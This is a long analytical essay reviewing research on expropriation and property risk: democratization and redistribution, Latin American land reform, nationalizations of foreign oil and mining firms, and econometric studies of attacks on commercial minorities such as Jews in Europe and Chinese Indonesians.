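Even so, the threat may be enough to make political change acceptable to the rich. Bedasso (2014), in *Political transition in a small open economy*, argues that the threat made democracy less unpleasant to South Africa's elite at the end of apartheid. It could also explain the weak link between inequality and taxation, if much of the income of the rich comes from capital that governments struggle to tax, as Luo and colleagues propose. Boix's claim is hard to test directly because nobody has a convincing measure of how mobile a whole country's assets are.

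### Rich people who wanted democracy

In both Boix's model and Acemoglu and Robinson's, the rich resist democracy because they fear the poor. Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, argue that many wealthy people had more to fear from the autocrat. Merchants and manufacturers who grew rich under a landed aristocracy had no say in government, so they demanded political rights to protect their property. If they are right, democracy should come sooner where new industries have made incomes unequal, and later where a few families own the land.

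Britain democratized before China even though its incomes were more unequal. Its Gini coefficient for income was 0.51 in 1867, the year of a major extension of the vote. China's was only 0.24 in 1880, because nearly everyone was poor.

Their main test covers 1850 to 1993 and uses income data for up to 55 countries. They count a country as democratic once at least half of its adult men can vote. Their measure of rural inequality multiplies the share of farmland outside family farms by the share of people living outside cities. An increase from the 3rd to the 97th percentile of income inequality made a transition to democracy four to six times more likely in a given year, while the same increase in rural inequality made it eight to twelve times less likely.

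The land result is consistent with Boix's theory, but the income result contradicts it. Ansell and Samuels also tested Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that democracy is most likely at moderate levels of inequality, and found no good evidence for it.

Neither of their main effects remained statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year, although this also removed about a third of the observations. In similar tests on data from 1955 to 2004, the income effect was marginally significant and the land effect was not significant. Their data also had gaps, which they filled by drawing straight lines between known values. The rural measure rises when more people live in the countryside, so it may partly reflect how little a country had industrialized.

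The study is also only indirect evidence about expropriation, because it measures when countries became democratic, not what happened to anyone's property. But it casts doubt on the assumption that a wealthy minority is safest under an autocrat. The minority's safety depends on whether the autocrat belongs to the same group or sees it as a target for expropriation.

### Who took the land in Latin America

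In *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, Michael Albertus recorded the private land that governments expropriated in 19 Latin American countries from 1951 to 1990. The total was about 140 million hectares, roughly the area of Spain, France and Germany combined.

Latin America belongs in the bottom right corner of the table above, because its owners' wealth was in land and very few people held most of it. When these countries became democratic, holdings larger than a family farm covered on average 78 percent of the cultivated land, compared with 56 percent in new democracies elsewhere. If poor voters seize wealth when they can, these elected governments should have taken a great deal of land.

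Democracies expropriated an average of 0.9 percent of cultivable land a year, while autocracies expropriated 1.9 percent. Albertus also looked at extreme cases, in which a government took at least 3 percent in one year. After accounting for income, population, civil war and other factors, he estimated that a democracy had a 6 percent chance of starting such a program within five years and an autocracy a 24 percent chance. In Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador and Peru, significantly more land changed hands under autocracy than under democracy. He found no country where the reverse was true.

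The median voter's wishes cannot explain expropriation by autocrats, who do not need the votes of the poor. In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), Albertus argues that rulers take land to get rid of powerful rivals and to reassure the group that brought them to power. *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation* analyzes the second motive. A new dictator's backers worry that he will desert them for the old elite, and he needs more than a promise to prove his loyalty. He can prove it by ruining the old elite, because a disloyal dictator would be unwilling to give up the chance to ally with it. Giving some of the seized land to peasants can then make unrest less likely.

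Rulers can redistribute land only if nobody can stop them. *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, a chapter of Albertus's book, describes how reform often fails because legislators cut off the money, landowners control the officials in charge or judges strike down the law. His chapter on other regions, *Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, lists 54 episodes of land redistribution outside Latin America since 1900. More than 80 percent took place where rulers had split from the landed elite and faced few institutional constraints. A landlord's safety thus seems to have depended heavily on whether he had friends in the government and whether anyone could block its reforms. A model containing only the rich and the poor leaves out both factors.

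### Objections to the land findings

Poor voters may have wanted the land but been afraid to take it. The two largest reforms under Latin American democracies, in Guatemala in the early 1950s and in Chile under Eduardo Frei and Salvador Allende, ended in military coups, and much of the land then went back to its former owners. The working version of *A Theory of Political Transitions* lists Guatemala, Chile and Brazil as places where the expectation of radical reform may have made a coup more likely. Albertus himself thinks fear of a coup moderated voters' demands. To that extent, the low figure for democracies reflects landowners' influence with the military and is weak evidence of how much the poor would take if they were free to choose.

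Some of the takings under autocracy also look like the revolt in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Nicaragua's revolutionaries expropriated 63 percent of the country's cultivable land in 1979, after overthrowing the Somoza dictatorship. Albertus classifies their government as an autocracy, so his averages count land taken after a popular uprising against a rich family as an autocratic seizure. That year alone accounts for about 0.16 percentage points of the 1.9 percent average. He included revolutions among the possible causes of extreme redistribution and found no significant separate effect. But when he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of autocracy fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

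Cristóbal Kay (2019), in *Land Reform in Latin America*, asks whether Albertus gave enough attention to autocracies that prevented or reversed land reform. Using a newer dataset, Bagnall (2025), in *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World*, identified 123 land reforms in 101 countries between 1945 and 2020. Reforms that took land without compensation were concentrated in authoritarian states, while democracies more often paid owners or relied on voluntary sales. But the 18 countries that carried out no reform were also disproportionately authoritarian. Albertus likewise found that autocracies varied more than democracies. Landowners under a dictator therefore could not easily predict whether they would lose everything or nothing.

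The poor did not necessarily receive what autocrats took. In a model by Davies and colleagues, an autocrat gives some land to the people who farm it, to weaken their opposition, and some to members of the elite, to secure their support. The reform can make landownership more unequal, especially if it was already very unequal.

Hectares of land don't measure everything voters can take. Marginal Revolution's *Who values democracy?* (2026) reproduces the summary of a study of stock markets in 90 countries over 200 years. Before and during transitions to democracy, investors demanded extra returns for holding shares, about as much as they do in financial crises. The study found a similar effect when it traced democratization to a change in Catholic doctrine, a cause outside the local economy, which suggests that investors weren't reacting to political turmoil alone. After successful transitions,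 the public sector grew, income inequality fell and workers received a larger share of national income. Shareholders apparently had reason to expect redistribution from new voters, even though Latin American landowners were more likely to lose their estates to a dictator than to a democracy.

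## Country records of nationalized oil, mines and plantations

Political scientists have counted seizures of foreign companies over most of the past century, but nobody has a worldwide list of the landlords and shopkeepers who lost property to their own governments. Governments often seized foreign oil fields, mines and plantations, and the seizures came in waves. Oil seizures were most likely when prices were high and the executive faced few constraints. What owners recovered depended a good deal on who was willing to act for them.

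### The rise and fall of expropriation

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin began the count that most later researchers extended. He counted the forced sale or seizure of any number of firms in one industry, in one country and one year, as a single act. From 1960 to 1976 he found 511 acts, in which 76 developing countries took 1,535 firms. The number of acts peaked at 83 in 1975, and by 1985 the total had reached only 598. More than 300 governments held power in the 79 countries on the list during those years, but 28 of them carried out most of the acts, 374 in all.

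Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, combined Kobrin's figures with older and newer ones to cover 1929 to 2004. They counted seizures, coerced sales and forced changes to contracts, whether or not the government paid compensation. Of the 162 states they list, 74 expropriated foreign direct investment (investment that gives the foreign owner some control over a business) at least once. The true number is probably higher, since they list Nigeria as never having done so, although it took over BP's oil holdings in 1979.

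Researchers disagree about what drove the wave and why it ended. Unrest seems a poor explanation. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor tried to reproduce a finding that governments facing more violence at home expropriated more, but found almost no relationship. Changes in violence accounted for at most 6.5 percent of the variation among 50 developing countries. In 35 of them, violence was lower in 1968–1976, at the height of the expropriations, than in the decade before.

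Minor blamed economic trouble instead, especially unstable export earnings. Writing in the early 1990s, he thought a new wave of expropriation was unlikely because governments had learned how badly they ran the firms they took and were now selling them, mostly to their own citizens. Tomz and Wright suggest that there was also less to take, because foreigners in the 1980s increasingly lent money to developing countries instead of buying businesses there. Falling oil and mineral prices are another possible explanation.

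Later counts show that expropriations became more frequent again from the mid-1990s, though they were still rarer than in the 1970s. They followed mineral prices, and mines and oil fields were the most exposed. That pattern is hard to explain if governments had held back only because they had learned a lesson about management. But mineral prices cannot explain why governments mostly stopped taking banks, factories and plantations, and Minor's explanation fits those cases better. His emphasis on economic trouble is more doubtful, because *Sovereign Defaults and Expropriations*, a study of developing countries since the 1970s, found no systematic link between expropriation and growth. It also found that the same countries tended to expropriate repeatedly and that right-wing governments expropriated less.

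### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for a mining company's loss of bargaining power after it invests. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps in this loss.

Suppose a mine would cost $1 billion to dig and would then earn $200 million a year above its running costs, while the company could earn 10 percent on its money elsewhere. Before digging starts, the government can demand at most $100 million a year in future taxes, because at any higher tax the company will invest in another country instead. If no other company knows how to reach the ore, the government may have to accept much less.

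Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot get the billion back. It will keep working for almost any positive return, so the government can raise the tax toward $200 million. This is more tempting if the mine turns out to be rich, because terms that seemed fair when it might have failed now seem too generous. The government still needs the company's engineers for a while, but that need fades as the company trains local staff, and eventually the state can take the mine and run it.

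The theory did much worse outside raw materials. Eden and colleagues report that foreign carmakers in Mexico had the least bargaining power when they were trying to enter the country, and gained more as local suppliers came to depend on them and the government hoped for newer technology. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign firms with more advanced technology were better able to keep their original terms. Skills gave a company lasting protection when it kept renewing them faster than the state could copy them.

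Oil companies adapted to the risk of expropriation by investing more slowly. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, studied the oil majors' projects that began production between 1974 and 1999. Investment, production and tax payments came about two years later in countries with weak institutions than in those with strong ones. The delay helps deter seizure because a government that expects its largest revenues later has more to lose by taking the project now.

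### Oil prices and weak institutions

If a high oil price makes a foreign company's profits look too large, a government could tax them. Seizing the company usually means producing less oil at a higher cost. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) is the standard study of why governments seize oil companies anyway.

Their answer starts from the commitment problem. The company and the government would both gain from a contract that raised the tax automatically with the price, but the government would have to enforce that contract against itself. It will keep the contract only while the future revenue from an efficient company is worth more than what it could seize today. A price spike raises the value of seizing now by more than the value of waiting, since the price will probably fall again. If the spike is large enough, the government takes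 the company even though the country ends up poorer.

To test this, they recorded whether each country expropriated a foreign oil producer in each year. They compared those decisions with how far the oil price was above its long-run trend, and with ratings of how democratic the country was and how tightly other institutions constrained its executive. VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, their summary of an earlier version of the paper, counts 73 nationalizations from 1960 to 2002. Most came in the 1970s, when prices were very high. Nationalizations nearly stopped in the 1980s and 1990s and returned when prices recovered. Governments were more likely to expropriate when the price was above trend and when institutions were weak. This remained true when they compared each country only with itself at other times, so fixed national traits such as culture or geology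 cannot explain it.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, reached similar conclusions using a different measure of nationalization, the founding of a majority state-owned oil company. Mahdavi estimates that a typical producer has about a 1 percent chance of nationalizing in a year with an average oil price, and about a 4 percent chance when the price is three standard deviations higher. Qatar's estimated chance rose from 35 percent to 62 percent when prices jumped after the 1973 Arab oil embargo.

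The annual risk of nationalization was typically low, yet governments carried out about 45 oil nationalizations in a sample of about 60 producing countries, because the risk was concentrated in a few years. Mahdavi's measure has problems, since a government can found an oil company without taking anyone's property. His model also estimated a 10 percent chance of nationalization in the United States in 1974.

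### Whether one seizure led to another

In these records, earlier expropriations mostly encouraged governments to expropriate. Mahdavi found that a country was more likely to nationalize its oil soon after others had done so, especially others in its own region. He attributes this to a lower risk of retaliation, because an oil importer would find it harder to boycott six exporters than one.

Leaders also compared their terms with their neighbors'. In 1971 the Shah of Iran accepted a higher tax rate on Western oil companies and regarded it as fair. The energy policy group SAIS ISEP recounts that the companies then gave several Arab states a better deal, and that the Shah demanded new terms. He took full control of the industry in 1973.

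Tomz and Wright found that defaults on foreign debt peaked in the 1930s and 1980s, while expropriations peaked in the 1970s. If seizing a foreign mine had ruined a government's reputation with all foreign investors, it would have had less reason to keep paying its foreign debts, and seizures and defaults should have come together. Lenders apparently did not treat the seizure of a mine as a sign that they would be next, though the changing mix of loans and direct investment could also explain part of the pattern. Over the whole period, however, countries that expropriated were much more likely to default at some point, so lenders who ignored seizures may have worried too little.

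Governments whose own citizens owned a great deal abroad had more reason to fear setting a precedent for expropriation. Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland appear among the states that never expropriated. But these countries also had strong courts and parliaments, so their restraint is only weak evidence that this fear held them back.

### Mexico, Chile and Saudi Arabia

Mexico's president, Lázaro Cárdenas, took over the foreign oil companies in March 1938, after they refused to obey a court ruling on wages. The companies organized a boycott and withheld tankers and equipment. Sinclair, an American firm, settled in 1940 for $8.5 million. The other American companies received about $24 million plus interest under a 1942 agreement, and the largest British company settled in 1947 for about $81 million plus interest. These sums were far below what the companies had demanded, and historians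 long described the settlements as a defeat for the owners. *The Empire Struck Back* (2011), by the economic historian Noel Maurer, finds instead that the American companies maneuvered a reluctant President Roosevelt into backing them and received more than their property was worth. Neither oil production nor oil workers' wages rose after the takeover.

Chile's Congress voted unanimously in July 1971 to nationalize the large copper mines, which brought in most of the country's export income. President Salvador Allende's government then subtracted $774 million of "excess profits" from the compensation, which left no compensation due for the biggest mines. Kennecott, one of the two main owners, had already sold Chile a majority stake in its mine, lent the proceeds back under a state guarantee, and built a network of foreign lenders and customers who would suffer if Chile broke its word. Anaconda,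 the other main owner, had no such allies in Chile. Eden and colleagues cite a 1973 study by Theodore Moran that found Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment and Anaconda recovered nothing.

That study appeared too early to include the later settlements. After the military overthrew Allende in September 1973, the new government agreed to pay Anaconda about $253 million and Kennecott about $68 million. Anaconda had to wait for this friendly government, while Kennecott had already received money from Allende's hostile one with the help of its allies.

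Both companies could also seek compensation from US taxpayers. In March 1971, the US government had more insurance against expropriation outstanding in Chile than in any other country, according to Resources for the Future's *Expropriating the Foreigner*. The article points out that such insurance may make investors less careful and governments less restrained.

Saudi Arabia acquired Aramco, the company that produced its oil, without breaking off relations with the four American firms that owned it. It bought 25 percent in 1973, reportedly for about $500 million, raised its share to 60 percent in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980. The full price is less certain because the parties did not publish the final terms. The American firms continued to supply technicians and buy the oil, so Saudi Arabia kept access to their skills and the firms still had a profitable business after losing ownership.

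Mahdavi thinks the earlier division of profits helps explain why the Saudis could wait. From 1930 to 1950, Britain consistently took more of the profit from Iranian oil than Iran did, while Saudi Arabia and the United States received nearly equal shares of the profit from Saudi oil.

### Iran, Guatemala and the outside protector

Iran's parliament nationalized the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, under Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh. Iran could still pump oil, but a boycott organized by Britain stopped nearly all of its exports. In August 1953 American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow Mossadegh, and a consortium of foreign companies took over production the next year. Anglo-Iranian kept only 40 percent of its former business, but received £25 million from Iran and further payments from its new partners. American companies received another 40 percent.

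Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, began a land reform in 1952 that took idle land from the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower. For one large tract, the government offered about $600,000 in bonds, the value United Fruit had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded almost $16 million. In June 1954, a force armed and trained by the CIA forced Árbenz from office, and the company got its land back. Historians disagree over whether the US government acted to protect United Fruit or out of fear of communism. Within weeks of the coup, the US Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the company, which suggests that protecting the company's property was not the US government's only concern.

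In *The Empire Trap* (2013), a study of American investors' losses across the twentieth century, Maurer finds that US sanctions or covert action obtained compensation at or above market value in almost every case through the 1970s. Claims of about $1.9 billion against Cuba, certified by a US commission, remain unpaid and are the main exception. Maurer's evidence suggests that US protection was more effective than the number of seizures alone implies, since most American owners who lost a mine received its market value. Such protection also prevented some seizures. Paltseva and colleagues argue that a credible military threat made it infeasible for governments to expropriate the oil majors before the 1970s.

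### Treaties and arbitration

From the 1960s, capital-exporting countries increasingly relied on treaties. A bilateral investment treaty usually lets a foreign investor take the host government to an international tribunal, often at the World Bank's arbitration center, without going through the host's courts. If the investor wins, it can try to seize the government's assets in other countries.

Developing countries signed many bilateral investment treaties while arguing in the United Nations against any general duty to pay full compensation. Guzmán explains this apparent contradiction in *Bilateral Investment Treaties*. These countries did better as a group if none could make a binding promise, because each could then improve its own terms after investors had committed their money. But each could also draw investment away from the others by promising more, so they competed by offering investors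 better terms.

ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned large projects in Venezuela in 2007 after refusing to give the state control. A tribunal awarded ConocoPhillips more than $8 billion in 2019, but years later the company had collected only a small part of what Venezuela owed it. In December 2025 President Trump demanded that Venezuela return oil and other assets he accused it of stealing. The following month, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on American drug charges.

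West African governments have recently taken or threatened several mines. Niger nationalized the Somaïr uranium mine in June 2025, taking it from the French state-owned company Orano. A tribunal told Niger not to sell the disputed uranium, but the government said it would and began moving it in November. In Mali, a court placed Barrick's huge gold complex under a state-appointed administrator in June 2025, as gold prices were setting records. Barrick regained control after a settlement that November, in which it reportedly paid Mali about $430 million and dropped its arbitration case.

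### Owners without a home state

These records may exaggerate the danger to resident owners in one respect. Foreign companies cannot vote and are easy targets for nationalist anger, and Tomz and Wright note that these companies have limited means of redress in domestic politics. A local factory owner, by contrast, may have relatives in parliament and employees who would march for him.

But local owners usually have no outside protector, and investment treaties generally do not let citizens sue their own state. The size of the losses is often unknown, even for foreign firms. *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says complete figures are virtually impossible to obtain. A count of expropriations therefore cannot show what share of their wealth owners typically lost.

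A count of foreign expropriations also cannot show whether a government that seized foreign property went on to take its own residents' property. Such a count would include Uganda's nationalizations of foreign companies in 1970 but not the shops that its resident Asians lost two years later. Mexico and Cuba both appear on Tomz and Wright's list, but Mexican industrialists kept their factories after 1938, while Cuba's government nationalized 382 large businesses, most of them Cuban-owned, on a single day in October 1960.

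## Statistical studies of violence against commercial minorities

Counts of seized mines and oil fields mostly omit resident minorities, who often lost their property to crowds. Economists have used police reports, newspapers and community histories to trace many of these attacks town by town. Their results suggest that providing a useful service protected a minority only while the majority could not learn the service or seize it, and that this protection could fail in a crisis.

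### Markets, elections and resentment

Amy Chua argued in *Markets, Democracy, and Ethnicity* (1998), and later in her book *World on Fire* (2003), that free markets and democracy are a dangerous combination in poor countries with a commercially dominant minority. Markets make the minority richer, while elections give power to a poor majority that resents it. In a review of the book, Chaulia cites her example of Kenya's Indians, who made up less than 2 percent of the population and gained far more than others from open markets because they had capital and contacts abroad. *Democracy, Markets, and Doomsaying*, another review, explains that politicians compete for votes by pointing to the gap in wealth.

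Chua predicted three reactions. The majority may turn against markets and confiscate or nationalize the minority's businesses. The minority and its allies may turn against democracy and support a ruler who protects their wealth. Or the majority may attack the minority itself. Times Higher Education's *A minority opinion on the returns of free trade and free votes* lists the Philippines and Kenya among her examples of the reaction against democracy, and Indonesia among her examples of attacks on the minority.

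Indonesia had seen the reaction against democracy first. During President Suharto's three decades in power, a few Chinese-Indonesian tycoons received licenses and monopolies and helped enrich his family. *World on Fire* (2003), a review of Chua's book in The American Prospect, describes such arrangements as minorities buying protection under crony capitalism. Most Chinese Indonesians were ordinary shopkeepers and traders with no connections to Suharto's circle. They were about 3 percent of the population, and Chua put the Chinese share of the private economy at about 70 percent, a much-repeated figure that is hard to verify.

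A financial crisis that began in 1997 destroyed most of the value of Indonesia's currency. In May 1998, after security forces shot and killed several student protesters, crowds in Jakarta and other cities looted and burned Chinese homes and shops. In *Vengeful majorities*, published in Prospect, Chua counts hundreds of looted properties and nearly 2,000 deaths. Many of the dead were poor Indonesians caught by fire in the shopping centers they were looting. Attackers also raped dozens of women, most of them ethnic Chinese. Soldiers did little to stop the crowds, and Suharto resigned a week later. Families who could afford it fled to Singapore and elsewhere, and owners bore most of their losses themselves. The majority suffered too, because Chinese traders had distributed much of the country's food and many of their shops were now closed.

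The May 1998 riots in Indonesia suggest that a minority that depends on one ruler's protection is in great danger when he falls. They are a weaker example of the harm democracy can do, because they happened under a dictator, a year before free elections. The governments that Indonesians elected afterward lifted a ban on celebrating Chinese festivals in public, and nothing on the scale of the riots has happened since.

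### A test across countries

*World on Fire* (2007), a paper by Dirk Bezemer and Richard Jong-A-Pin named after Chua's book, tests her argument with data on 107 countries from 1984 to 2003, comparing each country with itself over time. If Chua is right, violence should rise when a country becomes both more democratic and more open to the world economy, and it should rise most where a minority dominates business. They found no such pattern worldwide, but did find one in sub-Saharan Africa. The published version, *Democracy, globalization and ethnic violence* (2013), covers only that region.

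Chua described the problem as pervasive outside the West, so the worldwide result counts against her claim. The African result supports it modestly, because a pattern found in one region after a worldwide test failed to find it may be due to chance.

The test also had limits that could hide a real effect. There is no agreed list of market-dominant minorities, so Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin had to try several. They measured only violence, so a country that nationalized the minority's firms without bloodshed would count as evidence against Chua, although she predicted that outcome too. To explain why crowds attacked a minority in one town and left it alone in the next, researchers have to compare towns rather than countries.

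### Customers, competitors and workers

In *A Theory of Middleman Minorities* (1973), the sociologist Edna Bonacich argued that any group concentrated in trade and lending was likely to face hostility. Many such groups began as sojourners, people who planned to return home and therefore chose businesses they could sell quickly. They lent to one another and employed relatives who worked long hours for little pay. These practices helped them succeed but brought them into conflict with customers who resented their prices and interest rates, with local businesses they undercut, and with workers who feared for their own wages.

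A minority's usefulness should protect it from its customers but not from its competitors. A farmer who drives out the only moneylender for miles will have nowhere to borrow next spring, while a moneylender who drives out a rival gains the rival's customers. Economists have therefore tended to expect less violence where a minority does work that the majority does not do, whereas Bonacich's argument suggests that this specialization breeds resentment. There is some historical support for both views.

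### Services that others could not copy

*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) models the conditions under which trade should keep the peace. In the model, a town contains locals and nonlocals, who differ only in that the nonlocals have better places to go if they leave. Everyone can produce goods, move away or attack someone else.

If locals and nonlocals sell the same thing, a strong local who attacks a nonlocal takes his goods and also drives away a competitor. Another local is a less attractive target because he has nowhere else to go and will still be a competitor afterward. The ability to leave usually protects owners, but in this case it makes them more tempting to attack. If nonlocals sell something that locals want and cannot make, the ability to leave does protect them, because locals would have to go without it if the nonlocals left.

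Even then, peace is fragile if locals can learn to provide the service or can seize what it depends on, such as land, machines or money. It is also fragile if a few traders keep most of the profit, since in a bad year a desperate neighbor may value that profit more than future trade. Lasting peace therefore requires some way of sharing the gains.

Jha argued that Muslim merchants in India's ports met all these conditions from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The pilgrimage to Mecca created an enormous textile market that was closed to non-Muslims. Hindus could copy a land route by dividing it into short stages, each run by a local trader, but they could not divide an ocean crossing. Since any Muslim could follow the pilgrims, new traders kept entering the market, and competition held prices down.

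To test this, he compared South Asian towns that had been medieval ports with other towns in the region between 1850 and 1950. About 10 percent of the ports had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot in that period, compared with around 40 percent of the other towns. After he accounted for geography and medieval history, the ports had about one-fifth as many riots as similar towns. From 1950 to 1995 they still had less than half as many. The ports were on average poorer than nearby towns, had more Muslims, and were no less mixed.

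Other comparisons suggest that riots were more likely where Hindus and Muslims could do the same work. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy the Muslims' trade, were more prone to riots than similar towns elsewhere. So were non-port towns where skilled Hindu and Muslim craftsmen had competed for the same wealthy patrons in medieval times.

Jha's study covers only 59 medieval ports, and some riots in small towns may have gone unreported. Muslim traders may also have settled where people were already tolerant. Jha tried to rule this out by looking at ports that existed because of natural inlets on the medieval coast. The resulting estimates mostly pointed in the same direction as the main results, but few were precise enough to exclude chance.

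Europeans had taken over the ocean trade long before 1850, so the riot figures cannot show that rioters held back because they needed Muslim shipping. Jha argues that the old trade left behind habits and organizations that continued to keep the peace, such as joint businesses, separate crafts for each group and charities that served both. He contrasts the port of Surat with Ahmedabad, a former capital less than 140 miles away with a similar share of Muslims. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmedabad had 24 days of violence in which more than 324 people died, while Surat had far less violence. But riots in Surat had killed nearly 200 people in December 1992.

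The same theory suggests why the Chinese in Indonesia were attacked even though others could neither steal nor easily copy their trading network. Membership depended on family and community ties, so outsiders could not join and compete, and a small group kept much of the profit. Jha makes the same point about South Asians in East Africa. He considers the Ismailis, a Muslim community that paid for local services, an exception that other East Africans tolerated unusually well. Uganda still expelled them along with its other Asians in 1972.

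### Services that the majority learned to provide

For centuries the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, which gave Jews an advantage as moneylenders. The Reformation, which began in 1517, ended that advantage in the parts of Germany that became Protestant. *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) uses this change to study what happens to a minority when the majority enters its line of work.

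Becker and Pascali collected data on more than 1,000 German cities over about 600 years and compared how Protestant and Catholic areas changed after the Reformation. Persecution of Jews and the printing of anti-Jewish books became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. The shift was larger in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders. They concluded that Protestants who could now lend at interest had begun to compete with Jewish lenders and stood to gain if the Jews left.

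The main weakness of the comparison is that the Reformation changed much more than lending. Martin Luther published violent attacks on Jews in 1543, and his readers were mostly Protestant. Comparing cities with and without Jewish moneylenders helps, because Luther's readers lived in both. But this cannot fully separate the effects of lending from those of preaching if hostile preaching persuaded more people where they already owed Jews money.

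Rulers could also replace skilled minorities. Jha notes that Spain's monarchs had depended on educated Jews as administrators. After many Jews converted to Christianity, some by force, the converts could do the same work, and he thinks this helped bring about the expulsion of the remaining Jews in 1492. He speculates that public education may later have put educated minorities in western Europe and the United States at greater risk by training others for their jobs. This fits his view that skills protect people better than machines or land do, but only until enough others acquire them.

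### Debts that nobody could pay

Competition cannot explain the pattern of attacks on Jews in the Russian Empire. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) examines pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, in the Pale of Settlement, the western region where the empire required most of its Jews to live. In 1897 Jews made up about 11 percent of the people there, but 92 percent of the grain traders and 37 percent of the moneylenders. Hardly any were farmers, because the law kept most of them from owning farmland. Doing different work from the majority was not enough to keep them safe.

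The three economists divided the Pale into 576 squares, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, and recorded whether each square had a pogrom in each year from 1800 to 1927. They then matched the pogroms with crop failures, high grain prices and political turmoil, including lost wars, assassinations and revolutions.

On average, a square had about a 0.5 percent chance of a pogrom in a given year. Before 1917, bad harvests did not lead to pogroms when politics was calm, and even the great famine of 1891 set off no wave of violence. But during political turmoil, a local crop failure raised the chance by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8 points. When a square suffered both shocks during turmoil, the estimated chance of a pogrom ranged from about zero where none of the moneylenders and few of the grain traders were Jewish to 12.5 percent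 where all of them were.

Grosfeld and colleagues attribute this to how credit worked. Farmers borrowed at planting time and repaid after the harvest. If the harvest failed, lenders often postponed or forgave the debt to keep the customer, which in effect insured the village against bad weather.

Suppose a lender earns 20 rubles a year from a farmer who owes 100 and cannot repay it. The lender could recover 50 by seizing the farmer's horse, but would lose the farmer's business. If the lender values income a year from now at 90 percent of the same income today, the farmer's future business is worth 180 rubles, so the lender does better to wait. Now suppose a war or revolution gives the relationship only an even chance of surviving each year. The future business is then worth about 16 rubles, and he does better to take the horse.

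In 1881, for example, revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II, who had freed the serfs twenty years earlier, and peasants feared that his successor would make them serfs again. Lenders could no longer count on years of future business with them. According to this account, lenders demanded payment just when peasants could not pay, and peasants turned on the people whose loans had helped them through earlier bad years.

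The economists considered whether peasants had simply blamed Jews for their misfortunes. If so, pogroms should also have been more common where Jews dominated trade in goods unrelated to farming, but they were not. A breakdown of policing cannot explain the earlier waves either, since the authorities arrested 3,675 people for taking part in the pogroms of 1881 and tried 2,359 of them. Most Jews in the Pale were poor, so these attacks are an imperfect guide to the fate of wealthy minorities.

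The main weakness is that Jews did not become moneylenders at random, so the places where they did may have differed in other ways, including in how much their neighbors hated them. Grosfeld and colleagues measured earlier hatred by past attacks and by where antisemitic books were published, and controlling for these did not change the results. But their occupational data come from a single census near the end of the period, and they infer mainly from the pattern of violence that lenders called in debts.

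### Rulers who could not protect their lenders

Medieval rulers often invited Jews to settle because they wanted credit and taxes. In 1084 the bishop of Speyer wrote that bringing Jews to his town would add to its glory a thousandfold. A ruler who thought long-term had good reason to protect people who brought in so much revenue. But he could not always stop a mob, and in a bad year he might prefer to take everything they had at once, so Jews could not fully rely on his promise of protection, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.

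Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, tested how well such promises were kept when harvests were poor. They collected records of 1,366 persecutions of Jews, both violence and expulsions, in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. They compared these with estimates of temperature from April to September, when cold weather damaged crops. Normally, a Jewish community had about a 2 percent chance of persecution in a five-year period. If the previous five years had been about a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3 and 3.5 percent.

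A community facing a constant 2 percent risk of persecution per period would have about a one in three chance of at least one persecution over a century. At a risk of 3.5 percent, the chance would be about one in two.

Cold had a larger effect where soil was poor and where states were weak. In France, for example, the king let Jews return in 1315 on condition that they lend money and serve as his fiscal agents. Disastrous harvests followed until 1321. In 1320 a popular movement called the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles in the north and then Jews across the south. The crown protected Jews where it could, but crowds massacred them where royal authority was weak. Some contemporaries reported that people who owed money to Jews had encouraged the attackers.

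The Jews of France were useful mainly to the king, who taxed away much of what borrowers paid them. The crowd therefore saw their loans as part of royal taxation. When a ruler protects a minority for the revenue it brings him, his protection can increase hostility toward it and may not be sincere. Jha suggests that a ruler who sells protection to a minority has a reason to allow an occasional riot, because a riot reminds the minority why it pays him.

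The link between cold weather and persecution weakened over time. Anderson and colleagues attribute this partly to stronger states and partly to better markets that let towns buy food from elsewhere. In a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the study, they reported no discernible effect on expulsions after 1600. By then, though, England, France and Spain had expelled most of their Jews, so many of the remaining communities lived under rulers who had chosen to keep them or had let them return.

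The study's use of weather is a strength, since neither Jews nor their neighbors could cause a cold summer. But cold summers could also bring disease and war, so hunger may not explain the whole effect. The temperatures are also reconstructions, and because neighboring cities shared the same weather, the 936 cities do not provide 936 independent observations.

### Where the studies disagree

The studies differ most over whether crises make a useful minority more or less safe. In the Pale, pogroms during a crisis were most common where Jews dominated the services that farmers relied on. But Grosfeld and colleagues cite research by Jedwab and others on the Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347 and was far deadlier than any crop failure. That research found that towns spared their Jews where Jews provided lending and trade.

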